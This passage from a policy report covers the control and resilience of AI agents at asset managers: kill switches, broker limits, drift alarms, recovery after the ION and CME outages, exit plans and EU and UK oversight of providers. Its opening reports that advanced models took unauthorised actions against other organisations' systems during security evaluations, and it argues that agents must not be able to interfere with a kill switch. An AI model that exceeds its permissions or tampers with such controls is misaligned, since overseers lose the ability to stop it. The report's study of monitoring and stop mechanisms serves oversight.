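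The agent also must not be able to interfere with the switch. Martin reports that in security evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, advanced models took unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems. A control at the broker or the exchange is harder for an agent to interfere with than one on the manager's own servers. EU rules published by Better Regulation require exchanges to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders at the member's request, and to suspend the member's access.

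### Whose duty is it?

In the US, the duty falls on the broker. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) sets out Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight broke. According to SEC guidance, brokers with market access must establish, document and maintain risk controls. These controls must reject any order that would take a customer over a preset credit or capital threshold, which the SEC says applies "in the aggregate for each customer". An asset manager that trades through a broker has no duty under this rule, but must still manage its clients' money with care.

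In the EU, a manager's obligations depend on its licence and how it trades. EU algorithmic trading rules bind investment firms whose algorithms set details such as the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human involvement. Many firms that run separate accounts count as investment firms, but companies that only manage funds generally do not. A broker that gives clients direct electronic access to an exchange must run checks on their orders that are separate from any the clients run, and only the broker may change the limits.

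A manager shouldn't rely on these limits alone, because they mainly protect the broker. If five brokers each allow a manager $200 million of orders a day, a faulty agent can send $1 billion before the last limit trips, and no broker sees more than a fifth of it. Only the manager can add up its orders across all its brokers, so it needs its own limit on the total. Brokers may also manage their limits badly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of findings by the body that oversees American brokers, describes brokers that set unreasonable limits for institutional customers or didn't understand how their vendors' controls worked.

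### When stopping does harm

Suppose an agent is buying $40 million of bank shares for a fund and selling index futures of the same value. The fund should gain if banks outperform the market and be roughly unaffected if all shares fall together. Someone hits the kill switch when the agent has bought all the shares but sold only $10 million of futures. The fund now has $30 million of unintended market exposure. If all shares fall by 2% before anyone completes the hedge, the fund loses $600,000 on that exposure.

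If the agent's only fault was trading at slightly bad prices, at a cost of 0.1%, letting it trade the remaining $30 million would have cost $30,000. Shares might have risen instead, so the stop doesn't lose money on average, but it leaves the fund with a large risk that nobody chose. The stop may also cancel orders that protect the fund, such as a standing order to sell a share if its price falls below a certain level.

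A manager can reduce this problem when it designs the agent. If the agent alternates purchases of $1 million with sales of $1 million, a stop never leaves more than about $1 million unhedged. The manager can also build more than one kind of stop. The mildest blocks new trades but lets a simple program complete any hedge already under way, within a hard limit. The most drastic cancels everything. Staff should know in advance which one to use, since they will have little time to decide.

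The EU regulation partly addresses the problem. Firms must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and must have other arrangements for managing the orders and positions it leaves behind.

### Alarms for changed behaviour

An agent can change, for instance after a vendor's update, and still stay within every limit. Aldridge and Krawciw propose an alarm that compares an agent's decisions with the costs it faces.

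Suppose an agent plans to buy 10,000 shares but trims the order by 200 when trading costs turn out to be one cent a share higher than it expected. Its "regret" is how much worse off it would have been, by its own objective, if it had kept the original order. The first shares it drops were barely worth buying at the expected cost, so dropping them saves about a cent each. The last were almost worth keeping, so dropping them saves almost nothing. The average saving is half a cent per share, and the regret is 200 × $0.005 = $1. If the agent trims the order by 1,200 shares for the same cost increase after an update, the regret is $6, which shows that it now reacts to costs six times as strongly.

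The general identity is

regret = −∫₀¹ Δ × [π(c + uΔ) − π(c)] du

where c is the expected cost, Δ is the surprise, and π(c) is the order the agent would place at cost c. As u goes from 0 to 1, the surprise grows from nothing to its full size, and the integral adds up the agent's reactions along the way. In the example, the bracket is −200u shares and Δ is one cent, which gives 100 cents.

Averaged over many trades, regret is never larger than the negative of the covariance between costs and orders, a measure of how much they move together. It is exactly half that amount if orders respond linearly to costs. A firm can therefore run a rough version of the alarm using only its records of costs and orders. The exact version requires the ability to rerun the agent on altered costs with everything else unchanged, which Aldridge and Krawciw call replay access.

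Both versions were tested on 500 periods of artificial data, in which the agent's sensitivity to cost rose sixfold at period 300. The position limit stayed in force throughout, so a check for breaches would have found nothing. The exact version detected the change after seven periods and the rough one after 55. With one decision per trading day, those delays would be about a week and a half and 11 weeks. Neither version gave a false alarm in the 100 periods reserved for checking this. In repeated runs with different settings, the exact version always detected the change, with average delays of 4 to 11 periods. The rough version took about three times as long.

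These tests show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. Aldridge and Krawciw invented both the agent and the fault, and the fault was the kind the alarm measures. An agent that started buying the wrong company's shares while reacting to costs as before might never set it off. The identity also assumes that the agent optimises a fixed objective, which a language model that writes out a trading decision may not do. The exact version is fast because replay cancels out everything except the reaction to costs, but some of that noise returns when the same inputs produce different decisions, as they often do with language models.

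A second test suggests that choosing the statistic is harder. An artificial fraud-detection model began to reject 25% of honest customers in one group, up from 11%, while its overall rejection rate stayed the same. The ratio of regret to covariance triggered an alarm after 13 batches of 1,000 transactions, but total regret never did.

Aldridge and Krawciw also propose a stop based on the model's internal confidence. A model's stated confidence is unreliable, so they use internal signals, such as how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible answers just before it picks one. A 90–10 split between buying and selling indicates more confidence than 50–50. If confidence measured this way falls well below its normal range, the system stops. They develop the method for fraud decisions, where the stop sends a transaction to a person instead of rejecting it.

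For trading, Aldridge and Krawciw describe a halt to new positions as a low-cost default. That seems right for an agent between trades but wrong for one in the middle of a hedge. A manager that rents a closed model may also lack access to its internal signals. The stop can't catch confident mistakes, and an agent misled by a false headline may be very confident. Aldridge and Krawciw acknowledge this limit for agents that deal with customers, and add a fixed ceiling on what such an agent can do without approval, regardless of its confidence.

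### Harm that nobody can undo

All these alarms detect a problem and then react. Nagaraj and Lee argue that when harm is irreversible, this can't replace prevention, which means making the harmful action impossible.

In their argument, a firm can review, reverse or prevent actions. With enough review and reversal, recoverable harm shrinks towards zero. But if neither affects irreversible harm, the firm's worst-case loss can never fall below that harm, however much it spends on them.

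If an irreversible event costs at least θ and has a probability p below 1%, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases is at least θ × p ÷ 1%. In the paper's example, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.59%, so the bound is about $30,000. The simulated average is higher, at $148,000, because many events cost far more than the minimum. The firm in the example tolerates only $2,500, so it needs prevention. The paper also proves a version for systems in operation. If the harmful action takes no time, no monitor can react before it is complete. With one such event expected every 50 years, the chance of at least one in ten years is 18%, regardless of how many monitors the firm has.

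The conclusion assumes that review can't intercept the action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this, and note that if review blocks the action with probability q, the bound is multiplied by 1 − q. In their example, review would have to block 98.3% of irreversible actions to bring the $148,000 down to $2,500. The careful reviewer in the earlier example caught 90% of errors with a full check. Blocking irreversible actions at that rate would leave almost $15,000, which is a large reduction but still well above $2,500.

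The assumption holds when a monitor reads the log after a payment has gone out, but not when the payment first waits two hours in a queue, where an alarm can still stop it. A short delay can therefore make an irreversible action reversible, and many payments can wait two hours.

An asset manager can reverse most of its actions at a price, for example by buying back shares that a fund sold by mistake. Nagaraj and Lee's argument for removing an agent's ability to do damage is strongest for payments to the wrong account, leaks of client data, and valuations at which investors have already traded, because these are harder to reverse. A manager should follow their advice in these cases, for example by letting the agent pay only accounts that two people have already approved. This advice doesn't depend on the exact figures.

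### Unfinished work and trusted recovery

After a stop, staff need to know what the system had already done. In the DFSA's 2026 paper on AI and cyber resilience, recovery includes completing unfinished work, reconciling the results, and testing that recovery can be trusted. The paper is research and creates no requirements for firms.

Suppose a payment agent stops partway through 200 payments. The bank has confirmed 120. The agent sent another six without receiving confirmation, and never sent the other 74. If staff send all 80 unconfirmed payments, they may pay six people twice. If they send only the 74, six people may go unpaid, so they have to ask the bank about those six. Resending is safer if each payment has a unique reference number, since the bank can then reject duplicates.

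Restarting the agent creates the same risk again, because its own records may still list all 80 payments as due. Staff have to correct those records before restarting it. The DFSA paper's trusted recovery also covers identities and systems. If an attack caused the stop, the firm needs to know that nobody else still holds the agent's passwords.

For trading, the European Commission requires firms to reconcile their own logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and clearing members, in real time where those parties supply real-time data. A manager that does this every day will have much less to sort out after a system is stopped.

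### Designs for carrying on

Staff need a written list of the tasks that can't wait, and making one is the easiest way to prepare. At an asset manager, these tasks would include paying investors who redeem, meeting margin calls, settling trades, valuing funds and completing hedges. Research summaries and marketing documents can wait.

A simpler, rule-based program can take over much of the routine work. In the earlier backlog example, 400 tasks arrived each hour and one person could do ten. If a program that matches records by reference number, quantity and date clears 80% of the tasks, 80 an hour remain, and eight people can keep up instead of 40. The program must not depend on the provider that failed. It also needs regular use, because forgotten code can be dangerous, as Knight's Power Peg was. Running the program every day on a sample of real records keeps it current and provides a check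 on the AI.

People also need records they can read without the AI. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of evidence for reconstructing an agent's decision, including the inputs with their arrival times, the model version, what the agent had stored in memory, the reason and authorisation for each order, and the broker's own records. They rank the agent's own explanation as the weakest evidence. No study in their survey recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Taking over from the AI requires less than all ten, but staff should at least have a daily file of holdings, open orders and unfinished tasks, stored away from the AI and its provider.

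None of this helps if nobody remembers how to do the work by hand. Pilots' memory for procedures had faded after four months without flying, so one training day a year is probably too little. A fund accountant who does the work by hand one day a month would spend about 5% of her time on it, keep more of the skill, and notice when the procedures changed.

Drills test whether these preparations work. The EU regulation requires firms to train staff, plan for the loss of systems, staff and external suppliers, and test their plans every year. People can refresh their memory before an announced test, so it overstates how ready they are. A manager could instead switch off the AI for one function without warning for two hours on an ordinary morning, keeping it ready to restore if real harm threatens. The manager should record how long people took to start, how many tasks they did an hour and how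 many they got wrong. Some drills should remove several functions at once, since a shared provider's failure would do that.

### ION, January 2023

On 31 January 2023, ransomware hit a division of the software company ION. Banks and brokers used the division's programs to match, record and settle trades in futures and options. ION disconnected the affected servers, and 42 clients lost the service, including ABN Amro's clearing business and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

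Trading continued because the exchanges were unaffected, but the brokers could no longer process the trades automatically. Their staff went back to spreadsheets and entered trades by hand. The attack affected asset managers indirectly. They rely on brokers to confirm which derivatives they hold and how much margin they owe, and those confirmations were late or uncertain.

ION began to reconnect clients about a week after the attack. The criminal group LockBit said that someone had paid the ransom, and ION declined to comment. Before logging back in, clients needed evidence that the restored system was clean, because it might still contain the attackers' software. The DFSA calls this problem trusted recovery.

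The backlog lasted much longer than the outage. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, publishes a weekly report on traders' positions using data from brokers and other firms. Some firms could not send accurate data in time. The report due on 3 February came out on 24 February, and the CFTC took until March to catch up.

Working by hand kept the market going, and a US Treasury official said the attack posed no systemic risk. It helped that many of the brokers' staff still understood the process, and that the exchanges and clearing houses had independent records of every trade, from which a broker could rebuild its positions. An asset manager whose agent fails could also recover completed trades from such records, but they would not include work that exists only in the agent's memory, such as a half-finished plan to rebalance a fund.

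### CME, November 2025

CME Group runs some of the world's largest markets for futures on shares, government bonds, oil and gold. On the evening of 27 November 2025, Thanksgiving in the US, the cooling failed at the data centre near Chicago that houses its trading systems. CyrusOne owns the building, which it bought from CME in 2016, and leases space back to CME. As the machines overheated, CME halted trading. Futures and options did not reopen until 7:30 the next morning, Chicago time, more than ten hours later. CyrusOne later traced the failure to staff and contractors who had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather.

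CME had a backup site near New York but decided not to move to it. It later said the information it had at the time pointed to a short outage. Moving an exchange is also difficult, because its members have to connect to the other site and everyone must agree on which orders had traded before the move.

Waiting may well have been right at first. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the repair would be done within one hour and a 20% chance that it would take 11 hours, and that moving would take four hours.

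| Plan | Expected time without trading |
|---|---|
| Move at once | 4 hours |
| Wait for the repair, however long it takes | 3 hours |
| Wait one hour, then move if there is no repair | 1.8 hours |

These figures are invented, but the best plan is often to wait a while and then move. This is hard to do during the outage, because engineers may always seem to be an hour from a repair. A firm can avoid waiting too long by setting the deadline in advance and letting the person on duty act on it. An asset manager whose AI provider goes down faces the same choice between waiting and starting the manual process.

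Some brokers stopped offering the affected products during the outage, and others quoted prices they calculated themselves. The harm was limited because few people trade on a holiday night. On an ordinary day, a fund that hedges with index futures could have been unable to adjust its hedge for most of a session.

CME once had a human fallback. When its electronic market for agricultural futures failed in April 2014, traders went back to the trading floor and dealt in person. CME closed most of its futures pits the following year, which was sensible because hardly anyone used them, but it left traders with no floor to return to in 2025.

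### The cost of manual capacity

Keeping people who can work by hand costs money every year, even if an outage never comes. In the earlier staffing example, six people could keep up with the urgent tasks of one failed function, while three fell behind by 20 tasks an hour. Suppose the three extra people cost $150,000 a year each, or $450,000 in total, and each urgent task left undone costs $5,000.

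With only three people, a four-hour outage leaves 80 urgent tasks undone and costs $400,000. The extra staff would be worth their cost only if such outages happened more than once a year. An outage of five working days leaves 800 urgent tasks undone and costs $4 million, so the extra staff would pay for themselves if one happened every nine years. Few AI services have been down that long, though ION's clients and BNY Mellon both went without a critical system for about a week.

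Borrowing staff from other teams to do the manual work during an outage is much cheaper than employing people just for that. If three employees from other teams each practise the work one day a month, their time costs about $22,000 a year, which is worth paying even if a week-long outage happens only once in 180 years. But when a shared provider fails, the teams that are supposed to lend staff may be hit too. A firm that relies on borrowed staff therefore has to count each person toward only one team's backup, and its drills should include a day when every team needs them at once.

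Manual work also carries risk. People under pressure mistype amounts, as Citigroup's trader did, and they work more slowly. For research tools, where a delay does little harm, a manager can reasonably keep no manual capacity and accept the occasional lost day.

Left to themselves, firms will probably keep too little capacity where it does matter. A manager pays the whole cost of the extra staff, but investors and brokers share the harm if it can't value its funds. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when cyberattacks can spread between firms, each firm similarly spends too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to others.

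## Replacing providers and supervising them directly

An asset manager with few staff to do the work manually needs either a backup system for when its provider fails or a provider that fails less often. It can arrange the backup itself, but it has little influence over how often a large provider fails. Authorities in the EU and the UK have begun to supervise some providers directly.

### What one firm can do

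An exit plan documents how a firm will leave a provider without interrupting an important service. It names the replacement, the data to move and the people who will move it. It works best when there is time to switch, such as when a provider gives several months' notice that it is closing down or withdrawing a model. If the move takes three weeks, the plan is little help in a ten-hour outage.

| Measure | What it covers best | Main cost | How it can fail |
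|---|---|---|---|
| Exit plan | Closure, price rises, withdrawal with notice | Staff time, mostly for testing | The move takes longer than the notice period |
| Second cloud or model kept ready | Outages and sudden loss of access | A second contract and repeated tests | Both share a supplier, or the second is full |
| Portable data and prompts | Any switch | Keeping the copies current | Prompts written for one model work badly on another |
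| Open-weight model run in-house | Withdrawal and unannounced updates | Machines, engineers and security | The firm's own machines fail, or the model is too weak |
| Contract terms | Unannounced changes, poor information in an incident | Negotiation and higher fees | The provider refuses, or breaks the terms and pays little |

A second provider is the only one of these that can take over within minutes, and it can be smaller than the first. In the earlier backlog example, 400 tasks arrived each hour but only 50 were urgent, so a backup that handled only the urgent tasks would need an eighth of the capacity.

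A firm can protect itself against some outages without leaving its provider. On 20 October 2026, customers of Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Revolut and other banks reported problems during a Google Cloud outage (King, 2026, *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*). A power problem in a single London zone caused the outage, according to the consultant Neely (2026), in *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*. A zone is a part of a cloud region, usually with its own power and cooling. A firm that runs its system in two zones can survive the loss of one, but not a fault in software that both share. Monzo, another British bank, has gone further and built a completely separate backup bank, according to Neely.

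Portability means storing prompts, records and an agent's memory in formats that another provider's system can read. Searchable archives are a common problem. Many research assistants find documents through embeddings, lists of numbers a model produces to represent a text's meaning. Different models' embeddings aren't compatible, so a firm that changes models has to convert every document again, which it can only do if it has kept the original text. At 50 documents a second, converting an archive of 2 million takes about 11 hours.

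Running an open-weight model in-house protects an asset manager from a developer's decisions but makes the manager responsible for everything else. Suppose the machines cost $300,000 and last four years, and maintaining the model takes half the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year. That comes to $175,000 a year before electricity. A manager that pays a developer $40,000 a year for the same work would probably not switch, while one that pays $1 million a year might save money by switching.

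Contracts can require notice of model changes, rights to audit the provider and joint tests of how both sides would handle an incident. For an AI system, the most useful term is probably one that keeps the old and new versions available together for a period, so the customer has time to compare them. But an application vendor can't promise 30 days' notice if its own model developer gives it five. Using audit rights also requires someone who knows what to look for. Wraight reports that 54% of respondents to the 2026 UK survey named applying their model-risk principles to vendors' models as a governance difficulty.

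Supervisors increasingly want evidence that these arrangements work. techUK's *What the Bank of England’s 2026 Letter Means for UK Tech Resilience* (2026) interprets the Bank's letter to banks to mean that suppliers' assurances are no longer enough. Banks must be able to show that important services would continue if a critical technology provider failed.

Many firms would struggle to show this. In the 2026 UK survey, firms reportedly rated 37% of 169 cloud and computing relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace, and had a tested exit plan for only 35% of those, or about 22 of 63. Firms may have written plans for some of the other 41, but they have not tested them.

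### Moving a compliance agent to another model

Suppose a manager's agent checks 1,000 proposed trades a day against clients' mandates. Ordinary software handles numerical limits, such as a maximum of 5% in any one company. The agent handles wording that needs interpretation, such as a church pension fund's ban on companies with "material" income from gambling. About five trades a day break a rule of this kind. The developer of the agent's underlying model then announces that it will withdraw the model.

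Engineers first connect the second model and copy over the prompts and mandates. They check that the agent can still put a trade on hold and record its reasons, because models differ in how they use tools. This might take three days.

The manager then has to find out whether the new model catches breaches. A random sample of 1,000 past trades would contain about five, so a model that approved everything would score 99.5%. The test needs many known breaches. If the model misses a share m of breaches, the chance that it catches all n in a test is

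(1 − m)ⁿ

A model that misses 2% of breaches has about a 5% chance (0.98¹⁵⁰) of catching all 150 in a test. A perfect score on 150 breaches is therefore fairly strong evidence that the model misses fewer than 2%, while a perfect score on 30 would only suggest that it misses fewer than about 10%.

At five a day, collecting 150 breaches takes 30 working days. That is too long if the provider gives five days' notice, as Windsurf said Anthropic did. A manager that saves each breach as it happens will have them ready. It should save at least 300, because engineers will rewrite the prompt after seeing which breaches the model missed, and then need fresh cases for a fair test. The cases should also vary, since testing the model on 150 gambling companies shows little about how it applies a ban on weapons.

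False alarms matter too, because staff have to release each trade that is wrongly held. If the old model wrongly held 3% of permitted trades, or about 30 a day, a new model that wrongly holds 6% would raise that to about 60. At six minutes each, releasing them would take six hours a day instead of three. The manager should also run each test case several times, because a model can catch a breach on one run and miss it on the next.

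Finally, the two models run side by side for a week on live trades, and compliance staff examine every case where their outputs differ. Including five days for testing and corrections, the whole move takes 13 working days. The old model isn't available for comparison during an outage, so a manager that wants to switch within hours has to do all this in advance and repeat the test whenever either model changes.

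The preparation is affordable for one agent. If staff need ten minutes to label each of 300 breaches and 1,000 permitted trades, the labeling takes about 217 hours and costs about $22,000 at $100 an hour. Four retests a year at 20 hours each add $8,000 a year. For 40 agents, the same work would cost about $870,000 to set up and $320,000 a year. A sensible manager would therefore do it only for agents whose work can't wait.

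### Why individual prudence is not enough

As with staff for manual work, a firm that compares costs and benefits carefully may still choose too little protection. It will pay for a second provider if

chance of a long outage × its own loss > yearly cost

but the investment is worthwhile for everyone together if

chance of a long outage × (its own loss + others' losses) > yearly cost

Suppose a long outage has a 10% chance of happening each year and would cost a manager $2 million and its investors, brokers and other funds another $2 million. A second provider costs $300,000 a year. The manager declines to hire one because it expects to save only $200,000 a year, although the total expected saving is $400,000. Better advice would not change this decision, because the manager has correctly calculated its own costs and savings.

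Concern for reputation may push managers in the same direction. A manager that chose a small provider and suffered an outage alone has to explain that choice to its clients, whereas one hit by the same outage as half the industry can point to the news coverage. The market leader is therefore the safe choice for the person who signs the contract, even if it makes the market as a whole more fragile.

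Small managers also have little bargaining power. A cloud company is unlikely to rewrite its contract for a customer that pays $5,000 a month. If the contract refunds 10% of the monthly fee after an outage, the manager gets $500 towards its $2 million loss. Neely writes that such negotiations usually leave the customer-facing firm accountable, while the supplier keeps operational control and refuses unlimited liability.

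Firms can solve part of this problem by acting together. If 50 managers share a $100,000 audit of one provider, each pays $2,000 and the provider receives one team of auditors instead of 50. But sharing an audit doesn't remove the incentive to let others pay for diversification, so rules may be justified.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU has the broadest rules of this kind. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers fund management companies and investment firms as well as banks and insurers. It exempts the smallest managers of alternative funds, such as hedge funds and private equity funds.

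DORA requires an asset manager to keep a register of its contracts for technology services, assess whether it depends too heavily on one provider, and have exit strategies for services that support critical or important functions. Contracts for these services must include audit rights, notice periods and a transition period for moving elsewhere. This helps small managers, because a provider that wants to serve European financial firms can't simply refuse the terms.

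The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets then use the registers to decide which providers are critical. They consider

- how badly a large failure of the provider would affect financial services;
- how important the firms that rely on it are to the financial system;
- whether those firms use it for critical or important functions;
- how hard it would be to replace, including the difficulty of moving data and work.

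These criteria closely match the distinction between market share, criticality and substitutability. A provider has six weeks to respond before the authorities make a final decision.

One of the three authorities becomes the lead overseer of each designated provider. It can demand information, inspect premises and issue recommendations, for example on security or on the provider's use of subcontractors. A provider that withholds information can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months, or about 0.5% of a year's turnover in total. A provider has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it won't, and the overseer can't fine it just for refusing. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service.

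The authorities published their first list in November 2025. It has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* also names Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group, whose data many asset managers use every day. The list also includes FIS, which bought SunGard a few months after the fund accounting failure of 2015.

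### The UK's critical third parties regime

In the UK, the Treasury decides which providers to designate, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA supervise them jointly. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to no provider until the Treasury designated one.

A year later the Treasury had not designated any providers. The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay in January 2026, according to SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms*. The committee's report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), asked the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers before the end of the year, according to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*. In April the committee criticised the Treasury again, this time for not committing to that deadline, Insurance Journal reported.

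The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. Wraight still listed the same four companies in late November, so by then the Treasury had met the committee's request for cloud companies but not for AI companies.

Designated providers must follow six fundamental rules, similar to the high-level principles for regulated financial firms, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. Tech Monitor says they must also run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. Providers must also prepare for the orderly end of a critical service, including the return of customers' data in a usable form, which bears directly on exit plans.

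The regulators can gather information, assess a provider's resilience, and make and enforce rules, according to the government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Their powers cover only the critical services that a provider sells to the financial sector. The FCA stresses in *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) that financial firms remain responsible for their own checks and contingency plans. An asset manager therefore remains answerable to its clients even when the Bank of England supervises a provider it uses, such as Amazon.

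### The United States

American law gives regulators more power over banks' suppliers than over asset managers' suppliers. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, federal banking regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks, much as if the banks did the work themselves. The act does not cover investment advisers' suppliers.

In 2022 the SEC proposed a rule that would have required investment advisers to vet and monitor providers of important outsourced functions, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Even if adopted, the rule would not have let the SEC supervise cloud or AI companies directly. American asset managers still have a general duty to look after their clients' interests, which includes choosing suppliers with care, but this duty does little to change the incentive problem.

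### Are AI model developers covered?

Neither the UK's four designations nor the EU's November 2025 list includes a specialist model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. However, several of the listed companies also develop models, and many firms use other developers' models through the listed cloud providers.

If an asset manager uses Claude through Amazon's cloud in the UK, the regulators can examine whether Amazon's critical services stay available and recover properly. That would help with an outage at Amazon, but it would do little about an Anthropic update that made the model worse at reading mandates, because Anthropic is not designated. A manager that buys Claude directly from Anthropic gets even less protection, although Anthropic's own servers may run on a designated cloud.

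The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as giving technical information to companies that build on those models. But it doesn't require developers to keep a service running for financial customers or to help those customers leave.

It may be reasonable to wait before designating AI developers, because UK firms rate few of their AI systems as highly material and both regimes are meant for providers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The government says the law does not limit the number of designations, so the Treasury can add a developer later.

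Direct supervision is slow to start. More than 18 months passed between the start of the UK rules and the first supervision of any provider, even though cloud companies were obvious candidates. A manager can give an existing research tool authority over trades in far less time. Regulators should therefore probably collect data on model developers now, including which critical functions depend on them, even if designation would be premature.

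Reed and colleagues propose regulating the whole AI supply chain. The financial firm would remain primarily responsible, but developers and the companies that adapt their models would share responsibility according to what they know and control. This suits the example above, since only Anthropic could test an update before release and only the manager knows what its mandates require. Microsoft funded the research, and such rules would affect it as both a cloud company and a developer.

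### Rehearsing a provider's failure together

A firm can't learn from its own test whether its backup would work when every firm needs one at once. Suppose 20 managers share a main provider and a backup provider, and the backup has 50 units of spare capacity. Each manager needs five units. If they test on different days, all 20 pass. If the main provider fails, they need 100 units at the same time, and the backup can meet only half of that demand. Sector-wide exercises are the best way to find such problems before a real outage.

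The Bank of England is running a large stress test in 2026. According to its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the test explores the disruption of a cloud provider and is aligned with the industry simulation held in October. The Bank will publish its findings in summer 2027. The Bank invites firms that matter to the whole financial system, in rotation, and participation is voluntary. Most asset managers will therefore learn from the results without being tested themselves. In the previous test, participants provided data and attended workshops. One finding was that firms need to understand what happens when they disconnect from an affected institution, because disconnecting for safety can also stop essential services.

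US trade bodies run similar exercises. The securities industry's latest one, in November 2025, combined a hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, an outage at a market infrastructure company and a cyberattack. It had nearly 1,000 participants, according to SIFMA (2026). An earlier one, described in SIFMA's *Testing, Testing*, simulated the destruction of data at a widely used supplier hosted in the cloud. The fund industry's exercise is closest to the problem of hidden AI models. ICI's *Examining Broader Resiliency Challenges Beyond Traditional Cybersecurity Threats* describes a simulation of "fourth-party risk", in which a supplier fails because one of its own suppliers has failed.

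Providers should take part in the exercises as well, since only they know how much spare capacity they have. Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined financial authorities from several Asian countries in an exercise reported in Finextra's *APAC regulators conduct cloud crisis management exercise*. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, also proposes broader and more rigorous cloud exercises with outside participants, better information about cloud risks, and a working insurance market for those risks.

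Regulators would learn more from these exercises if some firms actually moved work. Twenty managers could each send a copy of an hour's tasks to their second providers at the same time, while their main systems kept running. This would test the second providers' capacity without putting clients' money at risk.

### Dependency registers and limits

A dependency register lists which firms rely on which providers and for what. DORA's register is a working example. Firms use it to record how replaceable each provider of a critical service is, whether an exit plan exists and whether they have identified an alternative. It also covers subcontractors that are essential to such a service. In principle, it should show when two applications that a manager bought as alternatives use the same foundation model.

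An annual register may miss a change of model, for example if a vendor switches in March and the manager finds out in December. A vendor can also refuse to name its model. A better register would require vendors to report model changes for critical services, if necessary only to the regulator. The regulator would have to guard this data, because attackers could use a list of finance's weakest dependencies.

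Regulators could go further and directly limit how many firms depend on the same provider. Suppose 50 of 100 asset managers run critical functions on one cloud, and a rule caps that cloud at 30 of them. Somebody must decide which 20 have to leave, and those 20 have to move complex systems at about the same time, possibly to less reliable providers. The EU's legislators considered strict caps inappropriate when they wrote DORA.

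A limit on switching time seems more practical. A regulator could require managers to show that they can resume, for example, fund valuation within a day without the main provider, and let them choose among a second provider, a simpler program and manual work. This would reduce the damage from a cloud provider's failure without limiting its market share. Neither kind of limit would do much to reduce correlated errors.

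### Objections to supervising providers

Providers will pass at least some of the cost of supervision on to their customers. The cost per customer should be small at a company with thousands of financial clients. Small vendors have fewer customers to share the cost, and even those that are never designated will face some, because their customers still need contracts that meet the rules. Suppose the legal and audit work costs $200,000. A vendor with ten financial customers has to recover $20,000 from each, while one with 5,000 needs only $40 from each. Rules meant to reduce dependence on large providers could therefore strengthen those providers. Standard contracts and shared audits would help small vendors most.

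Customers might also mistake designation for regulators' approval, even though the UK rules forbid providers to present it as an endorsement by regulators and the FCA says it is not the same as authorisation. Small managers that can't inspect a data centre themselves may be particularly likely to make this mistake.

Jurisdiction is a harder problem. Three of the four companies on the UK list are registered in Ireland or Luxembourg, and the Amazon outage that disrupted British banks in October 2025 began in Virginia. Under DORA, European financial firms can keep using a designated provider from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. But EU overseers can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the local authorities don't object. Cooperation between authorities helps, and the UK and the EU signed an agreement on operational resilience in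 January 2026, according to Vixio's *Resilience is Becoming a Core Strategic Imperative for the UK Payments Ecosystem*. But cooperation would not stop a government from ordering a provider in its own country to cut off foreign customers.

The strongest sanctions are also difficult to use. A regulator that orders firms to stop using a cloud provider they can't replace causes the disruption it was trying to prevent, and the provider knows this. Tested exit plans therefore strengthen supervision, because a threat to remove a provider's customers is credible only if those customers can leave.

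The Google Cloud outage came three months after UK supervision began, which is too soon to call the regime a failure, and no supervisor can prevent every power fault. Regulators can use the outage to investigate why the loss of one zone affected so many banks and whether Google or its customers had chosen to rely on that zone.

Even a successful regime would leave out many suppliers. UK Finance notes that the Bank of England also expects resilience from other important technology providers, whether or not the Treasury has designated them. An asset manager's most dangerous supplier may be a small company that values its complex bonds. If only a handful of managers use that company, its failure would not threaten the financial system, and no regulator is likely to designate it. Those managers will have to arrange a replacement for the company themselves.
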